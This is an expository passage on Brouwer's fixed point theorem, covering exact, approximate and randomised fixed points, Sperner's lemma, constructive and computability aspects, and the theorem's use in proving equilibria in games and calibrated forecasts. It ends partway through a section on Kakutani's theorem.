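# Brouwer's fixed point theorem and its approximate and randomised versions in proofs about equilibrium, forecasting and learning

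## What Brouwer's theorem says

Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology, says that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions. A fixed point of a function f is a point x with f(x) = x. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved the theorem in 1911. Others had proved special cases earlier, including Piers Bohl, who proved the three-dimensional case in 1904. By the 1950s economists and game theorists were using the theorem to prove that equilibria exist, and it later entered the study of forecasting and of learning. Much of that later work uses something weaker than an exact fixed point, because an exact one does not exist, is too hard to find, or is more than the proof needs. The substitute is either a point that the function moves only slightly or a random choice among several points for which the average movement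 is zero.

### The statement, word by word

In the usual modern form of Brouwer's theorem, if C is a nonempty compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space and f is a continuous function from C to C, then some x in C satisfies f(x) = x.

A set is *finite-dimensional* if a finite list of numbers specifies each of its points. A point on a sheet of paper takes two numbers, a point in a room takes three, and a probability distribution over a hundred outcomes takes ninety-nine. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Discs, triangles and solid cubes are convex, but crescents and rings are not. In finite dimensions, a set is *compact* if it is bounded, meaning that it fits in some box, and closed, meaning that it includes its own edge. A disc without its rim is not closed. A *continuous* function sends points that are close enough together to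 points that are close together, so it can fold or squash a set but not tear it. "From C to C" means that the function sends every point of C to a point in C.

Brilliant's *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* illustrates the theorem with two maps of the United States, one on top of the other, where a single point in Oklahoma stands for the same place on both. Even if you crumple a sheet of paper and drop it on an identical flat sheet, with nothing hanging over the edge, at least one point of the crumpled sheet lies directly above the matching point on the flat one.

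In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let C be the interval from a to b, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f maps C into itself, f(a) ≥ a and f(b) ≤ b, so g(a) ≥ 0 and g(b) ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, it must be zero at some x in C, and there f(x) = x. *Fixed Point Theorems* (Nachbar 2022), a set of lecture notes for economists, gives the same argument as a picture. The graph of f crosses a square from its left side to its right side, and the diagonal cuts the square in two, so the graph must meet the diagonal. For example, the cosine function maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, and its graph meets the diagonal near x = 0.739.

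This argument does not carry over to two dimensions. The graph of a function from a square to itself lies in four-dimensional space, and the counterpart of the diagonal is a two-dimensional plane, which does not divide that space, just as a straight wire does not divide a room. Nachbar points out that a proof has to rule out the graph spiralling around this plane without touching it. This took new ideas, which came in 1911 and in the simpler proofs that followed.

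### What goes wrong without each condition

If one condition fails, a function may still have a fixed point, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. Some counterexamples come much closer to having a fixed point than others.

Without boundedness, a continuous function may have no fixed point. For example, f(x) = x + 1 is continuous on the whole number line, but it moves every point by exactly 1. Tom Rocks Maths' *The Point That Refuses to Move* (2026) pairs this example with one where the set is bounded but lacks its edge. The function f(x) = x/2 on the numbers above 0, up to and including 1, is similar to the second example. The only solution of x/2 = x is 0, which is not in the set. Unlike x + 1, this function moves some points by arbitrarily small amounts. The point 0.002 moves by only 0.001, and points closer to 0 move even less.

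Nachbar shows why convexity matters with a half turn of a disc that has a round hole in the middle. The half turn is continuous and the ring is compact, but a point at distance r from the centre moves by 2r, so if the hole has radius 0.1, every point moves by at least 0.2. If the hole is filled in, the centre is a fixed point.

The theorem also holds for some sets that are not convex. A five-pointed star is not convex, but it can be stretched continuously into a pentagon and back again (mathematicians call such a two-way continuous stretching a homeomorphism). Suppose f is a continuous function from the star to itself. Mapping the pentagon to the star, applying f, and mapping back gives a continuous function from the pentagon to itself. The pentagon is convex, so this function has a fixed point, and the corresponding point of the star is a fixed point of f. The same argument works for a crescent.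 The theorem can therefore hold for a set with dents, although it fails for the ring because of its hole.

In infinite dimensions, a closed, bounded and convex set need not be compact, and Brouwer's theorem can fail on it. Consider the points that have one coordinate for every integer and whose squared coordinates add up to at most 1. They form a closed, bounded and convex ball. Math Counterexamples' *A homeomorphism of the unit ball having no fixed point* defines a continuous function from this ball to itself, which takes a point x, shifts every coordinate one place to the right, then adds (1 − length of x)/2 to coordinate 0. In a fixed point, all the coordinates before 0 would be equal, and so would all those from 0 onwards. Infinitely many equal numbers have a finite sum of squares only if they are all zero, so the fixed point would have to be the centre of the ball. But the function moves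 the centre by 1/2. Casini and Goebel, in *Why and How Much Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem Fails in Noncompact Setting*, credit Juliusz Schauder with extending the theorem to compact sets in infinite-dimensional spaces in 1930, and note that the statement is false without compactness.

### A function that jumps

Continuity remains, and the example for it will serve throughout. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

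f(x) = 1 if x is below 1/2, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

Nachbar uses this function to show why the theorem requires continuity. Its graph starts above the diagonal and jumps below it at 1/2 without touching it. The jump has to be downward, because a nondecreasing function from this interval to itself has a fixed point however many jumps it has.

The map sends points below 1/2 to 1 and points at or above 1/2 to 0. Every point moves by at least 1/2, so none is even approximately fixed.

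Now suppose x is random, equal to 0.49 with probability p and 0.5 with probability 1 − p. Since f(0.49) = 1 and f(0.5) = 0, the average of f(x) is p. The average of x is 0.5 − 0.01p. The two are equal when p = 0.5/1.01, or about 0.495. With this p, applying f leaves the average unchanged, although it moves each of the two possible points by about half the length of the interval.

The same calculation works for points further apart than 0.49 and 0.5. For any a below 1/2 and any b from 1/2 upwards, the averages agree when a has probability b/(1 + b − a). If a = 0 and b = 1, each has probability 1/2. Since f swaps them, every outcome moves by the full length of the interval, but the average does not change.

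### Exact, approximate and randomised fixed points

This gives three kinds of fixed point to keep apart.

An *exact* fixed point satisfies f(x) = x.

An *approximate* fixed point, or ε-fixed point, is a point that f moves by at most ε, where ε is a small positive number. It need not lie close to an exact fixed point. Nachbar gives the example of the cubic f(x) = −6x³ + 9x² − 3x + 4/9 on the interval from 0 to 1, whose graph crosses the diagonal at 1/6 and touches it from below at 2/3. If we subtract 0.001 from f, the graph no longer touches the diagonal near 2/3, and the only exact fixed point left is close to 1/6. But the new function moves 2/3 by only 0.001, even though 2/3 is about half the interval away from that fixed point.

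A *randomised* fixed point is a probability distribution over points that satisfies a fixed point condition on average. These conditions vary in strength. The most basic one defines an *expected fixed point*, which *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) describes as a distribution for which the average of f(x) − x is about zero. Both mixtures above qualify, but only the mixture of 0.49 and 0.5 is also *local*, meaning that all its possible points lie within a single small ball.

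For a continuous function, a local expected fixed point gives an approximate fixed point. If the possible points are close enough together, their images are close together too, so each point is near the average point and each image is near the average image. The two averages are equal, so the function moves each point only slightly. The argument fails for the jumping function because 0.49 and 0.5 are close together but their images are 1 apart.

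### Games, equilibria and forecasts

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game by a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over one player's actions. A player's mixed strategies form a line segment if there are two actions, a triangle if there are three, and a higher-dimensional version of a triangle if there are more. These sets are compact and convex, as is the set of combinations of one mixed strategy per player, so Brouwer's theorem applies to any continuous function from one of these sets to itself.

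Suppose two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each driver can go or wait. A driver who waits gets a payoff of 0. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other waits and −1 if both go and collide. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent mixed strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has three. In one, the first driver goes and the second waits, and in another they swap roles. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/2, so the cars collide a quarter of the time. Going then gives 1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages 0, the same as waiting, so neither driver gains by changing.

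A traffic light does better. It picks one driver at random, shows that driver green and shows the other red. The driver with the red light would get −1 by going, and the driver with the green light would lose 1 by waiting, so both obey. Each gets 1/2 on average and there are no collisions. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player gains by departing from the action recommended to them. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of any rule φ that replaces each recommended action with another of the player's choosing. Following φ must not raise that player's average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the draws are independent, so a player's recommendation gives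 no information about what the others will do.

A single day's weather cannot show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong, but it should rain on about 70% of all the days with that forecast. A forecaster is *calibrated* if this holds, in the long run, for every forecast they use. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) measures calibration error by taking the gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days it was announced, then averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of days. For example, if a forecaster announces 70% on six days, three of them rainy, and 25% on four days, one of them rainy, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A forecaster can be calibrated without much skill. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates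 between 0% and 100%.

### Why these proofs look for points that reproduce themselves

The definition of equilibrium is circular, because each player's best strategy depends on the others' strategies. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), Nash says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first gives its player the highest payoff available against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. To prove that an equilibrium exists, it is therefore enough to show that a suitable function has a fixed point, meaning a point it maps to itself. In 1951 Nash built a continuous function whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has at least one.

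In the crossing game, the second driver's best reply is almost the jumping function f. If the first driver goes with probability x, the best reply is to go when x is below 1/2 and to wait when x is above it. It differs from f only at 1/2, where going and waiting are equally good and any mixture is a best reply, including 1/2. This tie produces the third Nash equilibrium, and f has no such tie because it sends 1/2 only to 0. If x is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability and the second driver plays f(x), the result is the traffic light's distribution. The even mix of 0 and 1, which seemed a poor substitute for a fixed point, is therefore a correlated equilibrium of this game.

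Forecasts can be circular in the same way. If people react to a forecast of x, the chance of the event is some function f(x), and the forecast is right only if f(x) = x. Foster and Hart consider weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Here f is the jumping function again, and no forecaster who commits to a single number each day can be calibrated.

In learning, the circularity comes from hindsight. A learner looks back and considers whether replacing each choice x with φ(x), for some rule φ, would have given a higher payoff. If φ(x) = x, the rule leaves the choice unchanged and so cannot improve it. Often the learner does not need an exact fixed point. If the payoff is linear in x, the average gain from following φ depends only on the average of φ(x) − x, which is zero for an expected fixed point. Zhang and colleagues use this to handle rules whose exact fixed points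 are too hard to compute.

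## 1911 to 1963: approximate fixed points and the step to exact ones

Brouwer's own proof shows that an exact fixed point exists but gives no way to find one, or even a good approximation, as De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues point out in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017). A later proof, based on a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928, produces points that f moves as little as we like, then uses compactness to pass from these to an exact fixed point. Brouwer came to reject the exact theorem for philosophical reasons and kept only an approximate one.

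### Brouwer's proof

In 1883 Henri Poincaré stated that if n continuous functions on an n-dimensional cube each change sign between a different pair of opposite faces, then they are all zero at some common point. According to *The Bolzano-Poincaré-Miranda theorem in infinite dimensional Banach spaces* (2018), Poincaré gave no proof, the result was forgotten, and Miranda showed in 1940 that it is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, credit Jacques Hadamard with the first proof of Brouwer's theorem, in 1910.

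Brouwer's proof uses the *degree* of a map. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Brouwer degree* traces the idea to Augustin-Louis Cauchy's winding number of 1837, which counts how often a closed curve goes round a point. The degree of a map from a sphere to itself counts how often the map wraps the sphere around itself, with backward wrappings counted as negative. It stays the same when the map is continuously deformed, and it is 0 if the map misses any point.

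In modern terms, the argument that a continuous map f from a disc to itself has a fixed point starts with maps of the sphere. If a continuous map g from the sphere to itself has no fixed point, we can slide each g(x) along the shortest arc to the point opposite x. There is only one such arc, because g(x) is not x, so the slide is continuous. It deforms g into the map that sends every point to its opposite, whose degree is 1 or −1, depending on the dimension. So a map of degree 0 must have a fixed point. To apply this to f, we stretch the disc over the northern half of the sphere and let g fold the southern half onto the northern half and then apply f. This g sends no point south of the equator, so its degree is 0 and it has a fixed point. That point lies in the northern half, where g is just f, so it is a fixed point of f. The same argument works for balls in higher dimensions.

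According to *Reflections in a cup of coffee* (2016), the paper in which Brouwer introduced the degree ended with the fixed point theorem almost as an afterthought.

### Sperner's lemma

Suppose we divide a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and label every vertex of the small triangles 1, 2 or 3. A vertex on a side of the big triangle must take the label of one of that side's two ends, so the corners keep their own numbers. Vertices in the interior can have any label. By Sperner's lemma, the number of small triangles with all three labels is odd, so there is at least one.

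The proof treats the big triangle as a house and each small triangle as a room. An edge with ends labelled 1 and 2 is a door. A room with all three labels has exactly one door, a room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside can lie only on the side between corners 1 and 2. The labels along that side start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and the number of outside doors is odd.

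Suppose a walk enters the house through an outside door and leaves each room by its second door, if there is one. The walk can never return to a room, because each room it passes through has only two doors and it has used both. Since there are finitely many rooms, the walk ends either outside or in a room with one door, which has all three labels. Walks that end outside pair up outside doors. The number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of walks end in a room with all three labels. Any other rooms with all three labels are paired by walks that start and end inside the house, so the total number of such rooms is odd.

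In three dimensions the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and in n dimensions it becomes a *simplex* with n + 1 corners. A door is then a face of a small simplex whose corners have the labels 1 to n. All the outside doors lie on one face of the large simplex, and the lemma in dimension n − 1 shows that their number is odd.

According to Ivanov's *Sperner's lemma, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and cohomology* (2009), Sperner devised this lemma to prove theorems of Brouwer's other than the fixed point theorem, such as the one that spaces of different dimensions are not homeomorphic. His paper never mentions the fixed point theorem, although a common account says he wanted to simplify its proof. Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz later deduced the fixed point theorem from the lemma. James Alexander had proved a special case of the lemma by the same method two years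 before Sperner, according to *The lemmas of Alexander and Sperner* (2019). Ivanov also shows that the counting argument is a form of degree theory. The labels define a map from the subdivided simplex to the original one, and the number of fully labelled cells has the same parity as the degree of this map.

### Finding a point that f barely moves

Each point x of the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ that add up to 1. Let f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x) be the weights of f(x).

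Each vertex x gets a label i for which xᵢ is positive and fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ. At least one such i exists, because if f increased every positive weight, the weights of f(x) would add up to more than 1. If there are several, any will do. On the side opposite corner i the weight xᵢ is zero, so no vertex there has label i. This is the condition in Sperner's lemma, so some small triangle has all three labels.

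For example, let f rotate the triangle by a third of a turn, so that corner 1 goes to corner 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Cut the triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides, and label each vertex with the number of the weight that f reduces most. The midpoint between corners 1 and 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2, 0), and f sends it to (0, 1/2, 1/2), so its label is 1. The midpoint between 2 and 3 has label 2, and the one between 3 and 1 has label 3. The only outside door is between corner 2 and the midpoint labelled 1. It leads into the small triangle at corner 2, and from there into the middle triangle, which has all three labels. The fixed point of f is the centre of the original triangle, which lies inside the middle one.

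With such a coarse cut, f moves the vertices of the middle triangle a long way. The distance shrinks as the triangles get smaller. Let δ, the *mesh*, be the largest difference in any weight between two vertices of the same small triangle, and let η be the largest such difference between their images. Take any vertex x of a fully labelled triangle and any label i, and let v be the vertex with that label. Then

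fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(v) + η ≤ vᵢ + η ≤ xᵢ + δ + η.

So f increases no weight of x by more than δ + η. The weights of x and f(x) have the same sum, so if one weight falls, the other two together rise by the same amount. No weight therefore falls by more than 2(δ + η). In n dimensions the bound is n(δ + η).

We can choose the mesh δ, and η depends on how fast f varies. Suppose that f at most doubles differences in weights. If we divide each side of the triangle into 1,000 equal parts, we get a million small triangles with δ = 0.001 and η at most 0.002. Then f changes the weights of each vertex of a fully labelled triangle by at most 0.006. We can find such a triangle by following the doors instead of checking all the triangles, although the walk may be very long.

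### From approximate to exact

For any continuous f, this method gives a sequence of points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, where f moves the k-th point by at most 1/k. The sequence may not converge, but it is bounded, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem it has a subsequence that converges to some point x*. The simplex contains its boundary, so x* belongs to it. Since f is continuous, the images of the points in the subsequence converge to f(x*). The distance between the points and their images tends to zero, so f(x*) = x*.

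The proof uses every condition in Brouwer's theorem. Because f maps the simplex into itself, the weights of f(x) are non-negative and add up to 1, which the labelling and the bound both require. Convexity lets us work with a simplex, since any compact convex set can be stretched into a simplex of the same dimension, much as the star in the previous section becomes a pentagon. Continuity makes η small when the mesh is small, and compactness makes this happen everywhere in the simplex at once. The step to the limit also uses continuity and compactness.

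That step can fail even when f has ε-fixed points for every ε. In the earlier example of x/2, the points that barely move converge to 0, which is not in the set. On the nonnegative numbers, f(x) = x + 1/(1 + x) has ε-fixed points, but they tend to infinity as ε shrinks. If we add 0 to the domain of x/2 and let f(0) = 1, the domain becomes compact and contains the limit of the points that barely move. But f is discontinuous at 0 and has no fixed point.

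A continuous function f on a compact set, convex or not, has a fixed point if and only if it has an ε-fixed point for every ε above 0. An exact fixed point is an ε-fixed point for every ε, because f moves it by 0. Conversely, the distance from x to f(x) is a continuous function of x, so it has a smallest value on the compact set. If f has no fixed point, that value is positive, and f has no ε-fixed point for any smaller ε. An ε-fixed point for a single small ε does not guarantee an exact one. For example, a half turn of a ring whose hole has radius 0.001 moves some points by only 0.002 but has no fixed point.

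So the approximate theorem implies the exact one, but only with the help of compactness. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* (2025) makes the same point about Sperner's lemma. The proofs of Brouwer's theorem from the lemma also use results such as Bolzano–Weierstrass, though people often call the two equivalent because each has a proof from the other.

### An ε-fixed point can be far from every fixed point

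On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x + 0.001(1 − x). It moves every point by at most 0.001, so every point is a 0.001-fixed point. Its only exact fixed point is 1, so the approximate fixed point 0 is at the opposite end of the interval from it. In Nachbar's cubic, the misleading point was left over from a fixed point that a small change had removed, but here there was never a fixed point near 0.

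If we replace 0.001 by a smaller number, f moves 0 by less, and the fixed point stays at 1. So however small ε is, there is a function with an ε-fixed point at distance 1 from its only fixed point. None of these functions ever increases the distance between two points, so a limit on how fast f varies does not bound the distance to a fixed point, although it does bound how far f moves a point of a fully labelled triangle.

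If f shrinks all distances by a factor L below 1, an ε-fixed point lies within ε/(1 − L) of the fixed point. In the example, L is 0.999 and ε is 0.001, so the bound is 1, which is the actual distance.

As ε shrinks, the ε-fixed points of any one continuous function f on a compact set do get close to its fixed points. Given a distance r, the points at least r away from every fixed point form a compact set, so there is a smallest amount by which f moves any of them, and this amount is positive. If ε is below it, every ε-fixed point lies within r of a fixed point. But this threshold depends on the function, and finding it may be as hard as finding the fixed points. In the example it is 0.001r.

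### Brouwer's objection to his own theorem

Brouwer was a founder of intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics in which a proof that something exists must provide a way to construct it. Van Dalen (2009), in *Brouwer's ε-fixed point from Sperner's lemma*, recalls that when someone asked Brouwer whether the fixed point theorem was correct, he answered "no", because in general nobody can approximate the fixed point. Van Dalen adds that Brouwer had knowingly set his convictions aside while working on topology.

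A family of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 shows that finding a point that f hardly moves may not tell us where a fixed point is. Let f(x) = x + h(x) + c, where c is a number close to 0. On the middle third of the interval h(x) = 0, to the left of it h(x) = (1/3 − x)/2, and to the right h(x) = (2/3 − x)/2. If c is positive, however small, the only fixed point is 2/3 + 2c. If c is negative, the only fixed point is 1/3 + 2c. Suppose a program computes better and better approximations to c, and all of them so far are 0. We know that f hardly moves the point 1/2, because the distance it moves is exactly |c|. But we cannot name a number that is sure to lie within 0.1 of a fixed point, because the only fixed point may be near 1/3 or near 2/3.

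If c is computable, meaning that a program can approximate it to any accuracy, then one of the fixed points is too, even if we cannot tell which number it is. Potgieter (2008) notes in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* that every computable function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point. But in one dimension there is no general method for finding such a point from the function.

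In two dimensions, a computable map may have no computable fixed point. In 1963 the Soviet logician V. P. Orevkov constructed a computable map of the square that moves every computable point. He used a program to generate a sequence of intervals that cover all the computable numbers between 0 and 1 but leave out some of the others. Products of these intervals are rectangles that cover all the computable points of the square. Orevkov's map sends the rectangles, one after another, to the edge of the square, leaving points on the edge where they are, and then gives the square a quarter turn. Every computable point ends up on the edge, so a computable fixed point would have to lie there too, but the quarter turn moves every point of the edge.

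This does not contradict Brouwer's theorem, because the map applies only to computable points and, as Potgieter explains, has no continuous extension to the whole square. In 1985 Günter Baigger constructed a computable map that is continuous on the whole square, so it has fixed points, but none of them is computable. A program can still use Sperner's method to find an ε-fixed point of this map for every ε. Some subsequence of these points converges to a fixed point, but no program can pick out such a subsequence with a known rate of convergence, because its limit would then be computable.

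Logicians have since shown that what the exact theorem adds to the approximate one is *weak König's lemma*. The lemma is about trees made of finite strings of 0s and 1s, where a tree that contains a string also contains all its beginnings. The lemma is that every infinite tree of this kind contains an infinite path, an endless sequence of 0s and 1s whose beginnings are all in the tree. It is not constructive, since Stephen Kleene found an infinite tree that a program can generate but that has no computable infinite path.

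Potgieter shows how to represent fixed points as infinite paths in a tree. He divides the square into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, and labels each small square with a string of 0s and 1s. A string stays in the tree until a computation has ruled out a fixed point in its square, so each infinite path describes a shrinking sequence of squares that closes in on a fixed point. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, goes in the opposite direction and builds, from any infinite tree, a continuous map of the square whose fixed points encode infinite paths in the tree. This map generalises Orevkov's. Naoki Shioji and Kazuyuki Tanaka had proved in 1990 that the theorem and the lemma are equivalent in a weak system with ordinary logic, whereas Kawai's proof needs only a weak system with Brouwer's intuitionistic logic.

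In the same system, Kawai uses the argument from labels to prove the approximate theorem without weak König's lemma. He assumes that f is uniformly continuous, with a known rule for how close two points must be for their images to be within a given distance. If f is only continuous at each point, even the approximate theorem needs an extra principle. Veldman (2009), in *Brouwer's approximate fixed-point theorem is equivalent to Brouwer's fan theorem*, identifies this principle as the fan theorem, a statement about trees that Brouwer accepted.

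Brattka and colleagues compare theorems by how hard it is to compute the objects whose existence they guarantee. By this measure, finding a fixed point in dimension two or higher is as hard as finding an infinite path in a tree. In dimension one it is only as hard as finding a crossing point in the intermediate value theorem, which is strictly easier.

Brouwer offered a replacement for his theorem. Brattka and colleagues note that he had already recognised that an approximate version is constructive. His *An intuitionist correction of the fixed-point theorem on the sphere* appeared in the Proceedings of the Royal Society in June 1952, after a favourable *Referee's report by Maxwell Herman Alexander Newman* (1952).

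### Functions with small jumps

The approximate theorem also has the advantage that it still holds when a function has small jumps. Let f(x) = 0.51 if x is below 1/2, and 0.49 otherwise. This is the jumping function of the previous section with a jump of 0.02 instead of 1. It has no fixed point, but it moves 1/2 by only 0.01.

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani had dealt with jumps by letting a function take a whole convex set of values at a point. Klee (1961), in *Stability of the fixed-point property*, kept functions single-valued and settled for approximate fixed points. A function f is *ε-continuous* if every point has a neighbourhood whose image has diameter at most ε, so f may jump by at most ε. Klee proved that an ε-continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has an ε′-fixed point for every ε′ above ε. The set may lie in any normed space, including an infinite-dimensional one.

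In finite dimensions the bound can be lower. Adams and Frick (2025), in *An optimal Brouwer's fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions*, show that on an n-dimensional ball, with ordinary distances, ε′ need only exceed ε/Rₙ, where Rₙ is the square root of 2(n + 1)/n. Rₙ is 2 in one dimension and about 1.73 in two, and it falls towards 1.41 as n grows. They also show that no smaller bound holds. In one dimension, a function with a single jump, like the one above, proves this. The original jumping function, with its jump of 1, also attains the bound, since the point it moves least, 1/2, moves by exactly 1/2. Klee's bound is trivial here, since no point of the interval can move by more than 1.

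The proof replaces f by a continuous function F. Adams and Frick choose a fine grid of points z in the ball and define F(x) as a weighted average of the values f(z) at the grid points near x, with weights that vary continuously with x. By Brouwer's theorem there is a point y with F(y) = y, so y is a weighted average of the values f(z) at grid points close to y. If f is ε-continuous and the grid is fine enough, these values lie within about ε of one another, so each is within about ε of their average y. This already gives Klee's bound. Heinrich Jung's theorem about sets of a given diameter implies that at least one of the values lies within about ε/Rₙ of y. The corresponding grid point is also close to y, so f moves it by little more than ε/Rₙ.

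The weights in this proof are a probability distribution over grid points z near y, and the average of f(z) under it is y. The average of z is also close to y, because all the grid points are. The distribution is therefore a local expected fixed point, up to an error that shrinks with the grid spacing. This part of the argument works for jumps of any size, and they have to be small only for the last step, from the distribution to a single point.

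## 1928 to 1954: proofs that equilibria and self-fulfilling predictions exist

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the first general theorem about equilibrium in games. He did not mention fixed points in his proof, but found the connection with Brouwer's theorem a few years later while working on a model of economic growth. By 1954 game theorists and economists were using fixed points to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and that a forecast can come true even when people react to it.

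### The minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. A player who had to reveal their choice first would lose every time, because the other would respond with the winning face.

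Mixed strategies remove this disadvantage. If the first player plays heads with probability x and the second with probability y, the first player's average payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1). This is 0 if either player plays heads with probability 1/2, whatever the other does. A player who mixes evenly can therefore announce the probabilities without harm, as long as the side actually chosen stays hidden.

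Von Neumann proved that something similar holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. The *minimax theorem* is that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left the first player commits to a mixed strategy and the second replies to it, and on the right they swap roles. Committing first never helps, so the left side is at most the right side. The theorem is that the two sides are equal, so committing first does not hurt either.

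Kjeldsen (2001), *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel introduced mixed strategies in 1921. Borel showed that in symmetric games with three actions, and later with five, a player always has a mixed strategy that avoids losing on average. He expected this to fail for games with many actions, but by 1926 he considered the question open.

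Von Neumann's proof swaps the maximum and the minimum one coordinate at a time, which reduces the problem to a function of two numbers, ξ and η. The first player picks ξ to make the function large, and the second picks η to make it small. For each ξ, the best replies η form an interval. The first player's best replies to each of these η, taken together, form another interval, H(ξ). Von Neumann showed that some ξ lies in its own interval H(ξ). This ξ and a suitable η are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by choosing a different number. This ξ is a fixed point of the interval-valued map H, and later writers often described the proof that way, but Kjeldsen finds no sign that von Neumann did so in 1928.

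Von Neumann made the connection in a paper that he read at Princeton in 1932 and published in German a few years later. It appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945). The model describes an economy in which goods are made from other goods, and the problem is to find production levels, prices, a growth rate and an interest rate that are consistent with one another. To solve it, von Neumann proved a lemma about two compact convex sets S and T and two closed sets V and W of pairs (x, y), with x in S and y in T. Suppose that for every x, the points y with (x, y) in V form a nonempty convex set, and that for every y, the points x with (x, y) in W also form a nonempty convex set. Then some pair belongs to both V and W. In a zero-sum game, we can let V contain the pairs in which y is a best reply to x, and W those in which x is a best reply to y. A pair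 in both sets is an equilibrium.

To prove the lemma, von Neumann assigned to each x a single y, the centre of gravity of the points paired with x in V. These choices may jump as x varies, so he replaced each by a weighted average of the choices at points near x, with weights that fade to zero as the distance from x grows. The averages vary continuously with x, and if they are taken over a small enough neighbourhood, the resulting pairs lie close to V. He did the same for W with the roles of x and y reversed. This gives a continuous function from S to T and another from T to S, and by Brouwer's theorem their composition has a fixed point in S. That point and its image in T form a pair close to both V and W. Since the pair can be made as close as we like and both sets are compact, V and W intersect. Adams and Frick's proof for functions with small jumps, in the previous section, uses the same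 kind of averaging.

Von Neumann observed in a footnote that the growth problem is "oddly connected" with the theory of games. If every process uses up one unit of every good, the growth problem becomes the minimax problem of 1928.

### Proofs without fixed points

Proving the minimax theorem does not require Brouwer's theorem. Jean Ville published the first algebraic proof in 1938. According to Kjeldsen, the economist Oskar Morgenstern found it by chance in a library and showed it to von Neumann, and it inspired the proof in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The 1944 proof uses the fact that a plane can separate a convex set from a point outside it.

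One version of the argument starts with a fixed number w. Each mixed strategy of the second player gives a list of the first player's payoffs, one for each action, and these lists form a convex set K. Let D be the set of all lists in which no entry is above w. If K and D share a list, the second player has a strategy that holds the first player to w or less.

If K and D do not meet, a plane separates them, so there are weights ξ, not all zero, for which every list in K has a weighted sum at least as large as that of every list in D. No weight can be negative, because the entries of lists in D can be as far below zero as we like, and a negative weight would make their weighted sums arbitrarily large. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1, making ξ a mixed strategy for the first player. The list with w in every place belongs to D and has weighted sum w, so the first player gets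 at least w by playing ξ, whatever the second player does.

So for every w, either the second player can hold the first to at most w or the first can guarantee at least w. If the two sides of the minimax theorem differed, neither would be possible for a w strictly between them, so the two sides are equal.

Linear programming, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, gives a third kind of proof and a method of calculation. Theorem of the Day works through a small example. The method first adds a constant to the payoffs to make them all positive. Suppose that the second player's probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on hold the first player to an expected payoff of at most v. Dividing each probability by v gives numbers that add up to 1/v, so minimising v means maximising their sum, subject to linear constraints. The first player's problem is the *dual* of this one, and by the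 duality theorem the two have the same optimal value.

These proofs depend on the players having exactly opposed interests, so that a single number measures how both are doing. Proofs for other games still require fixed points, and even approximate equilibria of those games can be very hard to compute. A later proof that calibrated forecasts exist uses the minimax theorem.

### Kakutani's theorem

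Von Neumann's lemma is about sets of best replies, since a player may have several equally good ones. Kakutani (1941) simplified it in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*. Let C be a compact convex set, and let Φ assign to each point x of C a nonempty closed convex subset Φ(x) of C. Suppose Φ has a *closed graph*, meaning that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in Φ(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in Φ(x). Then some point x belongs to its own set Φ(x). If every set Φ(x) is a single point, this is Brouwer's theorem.

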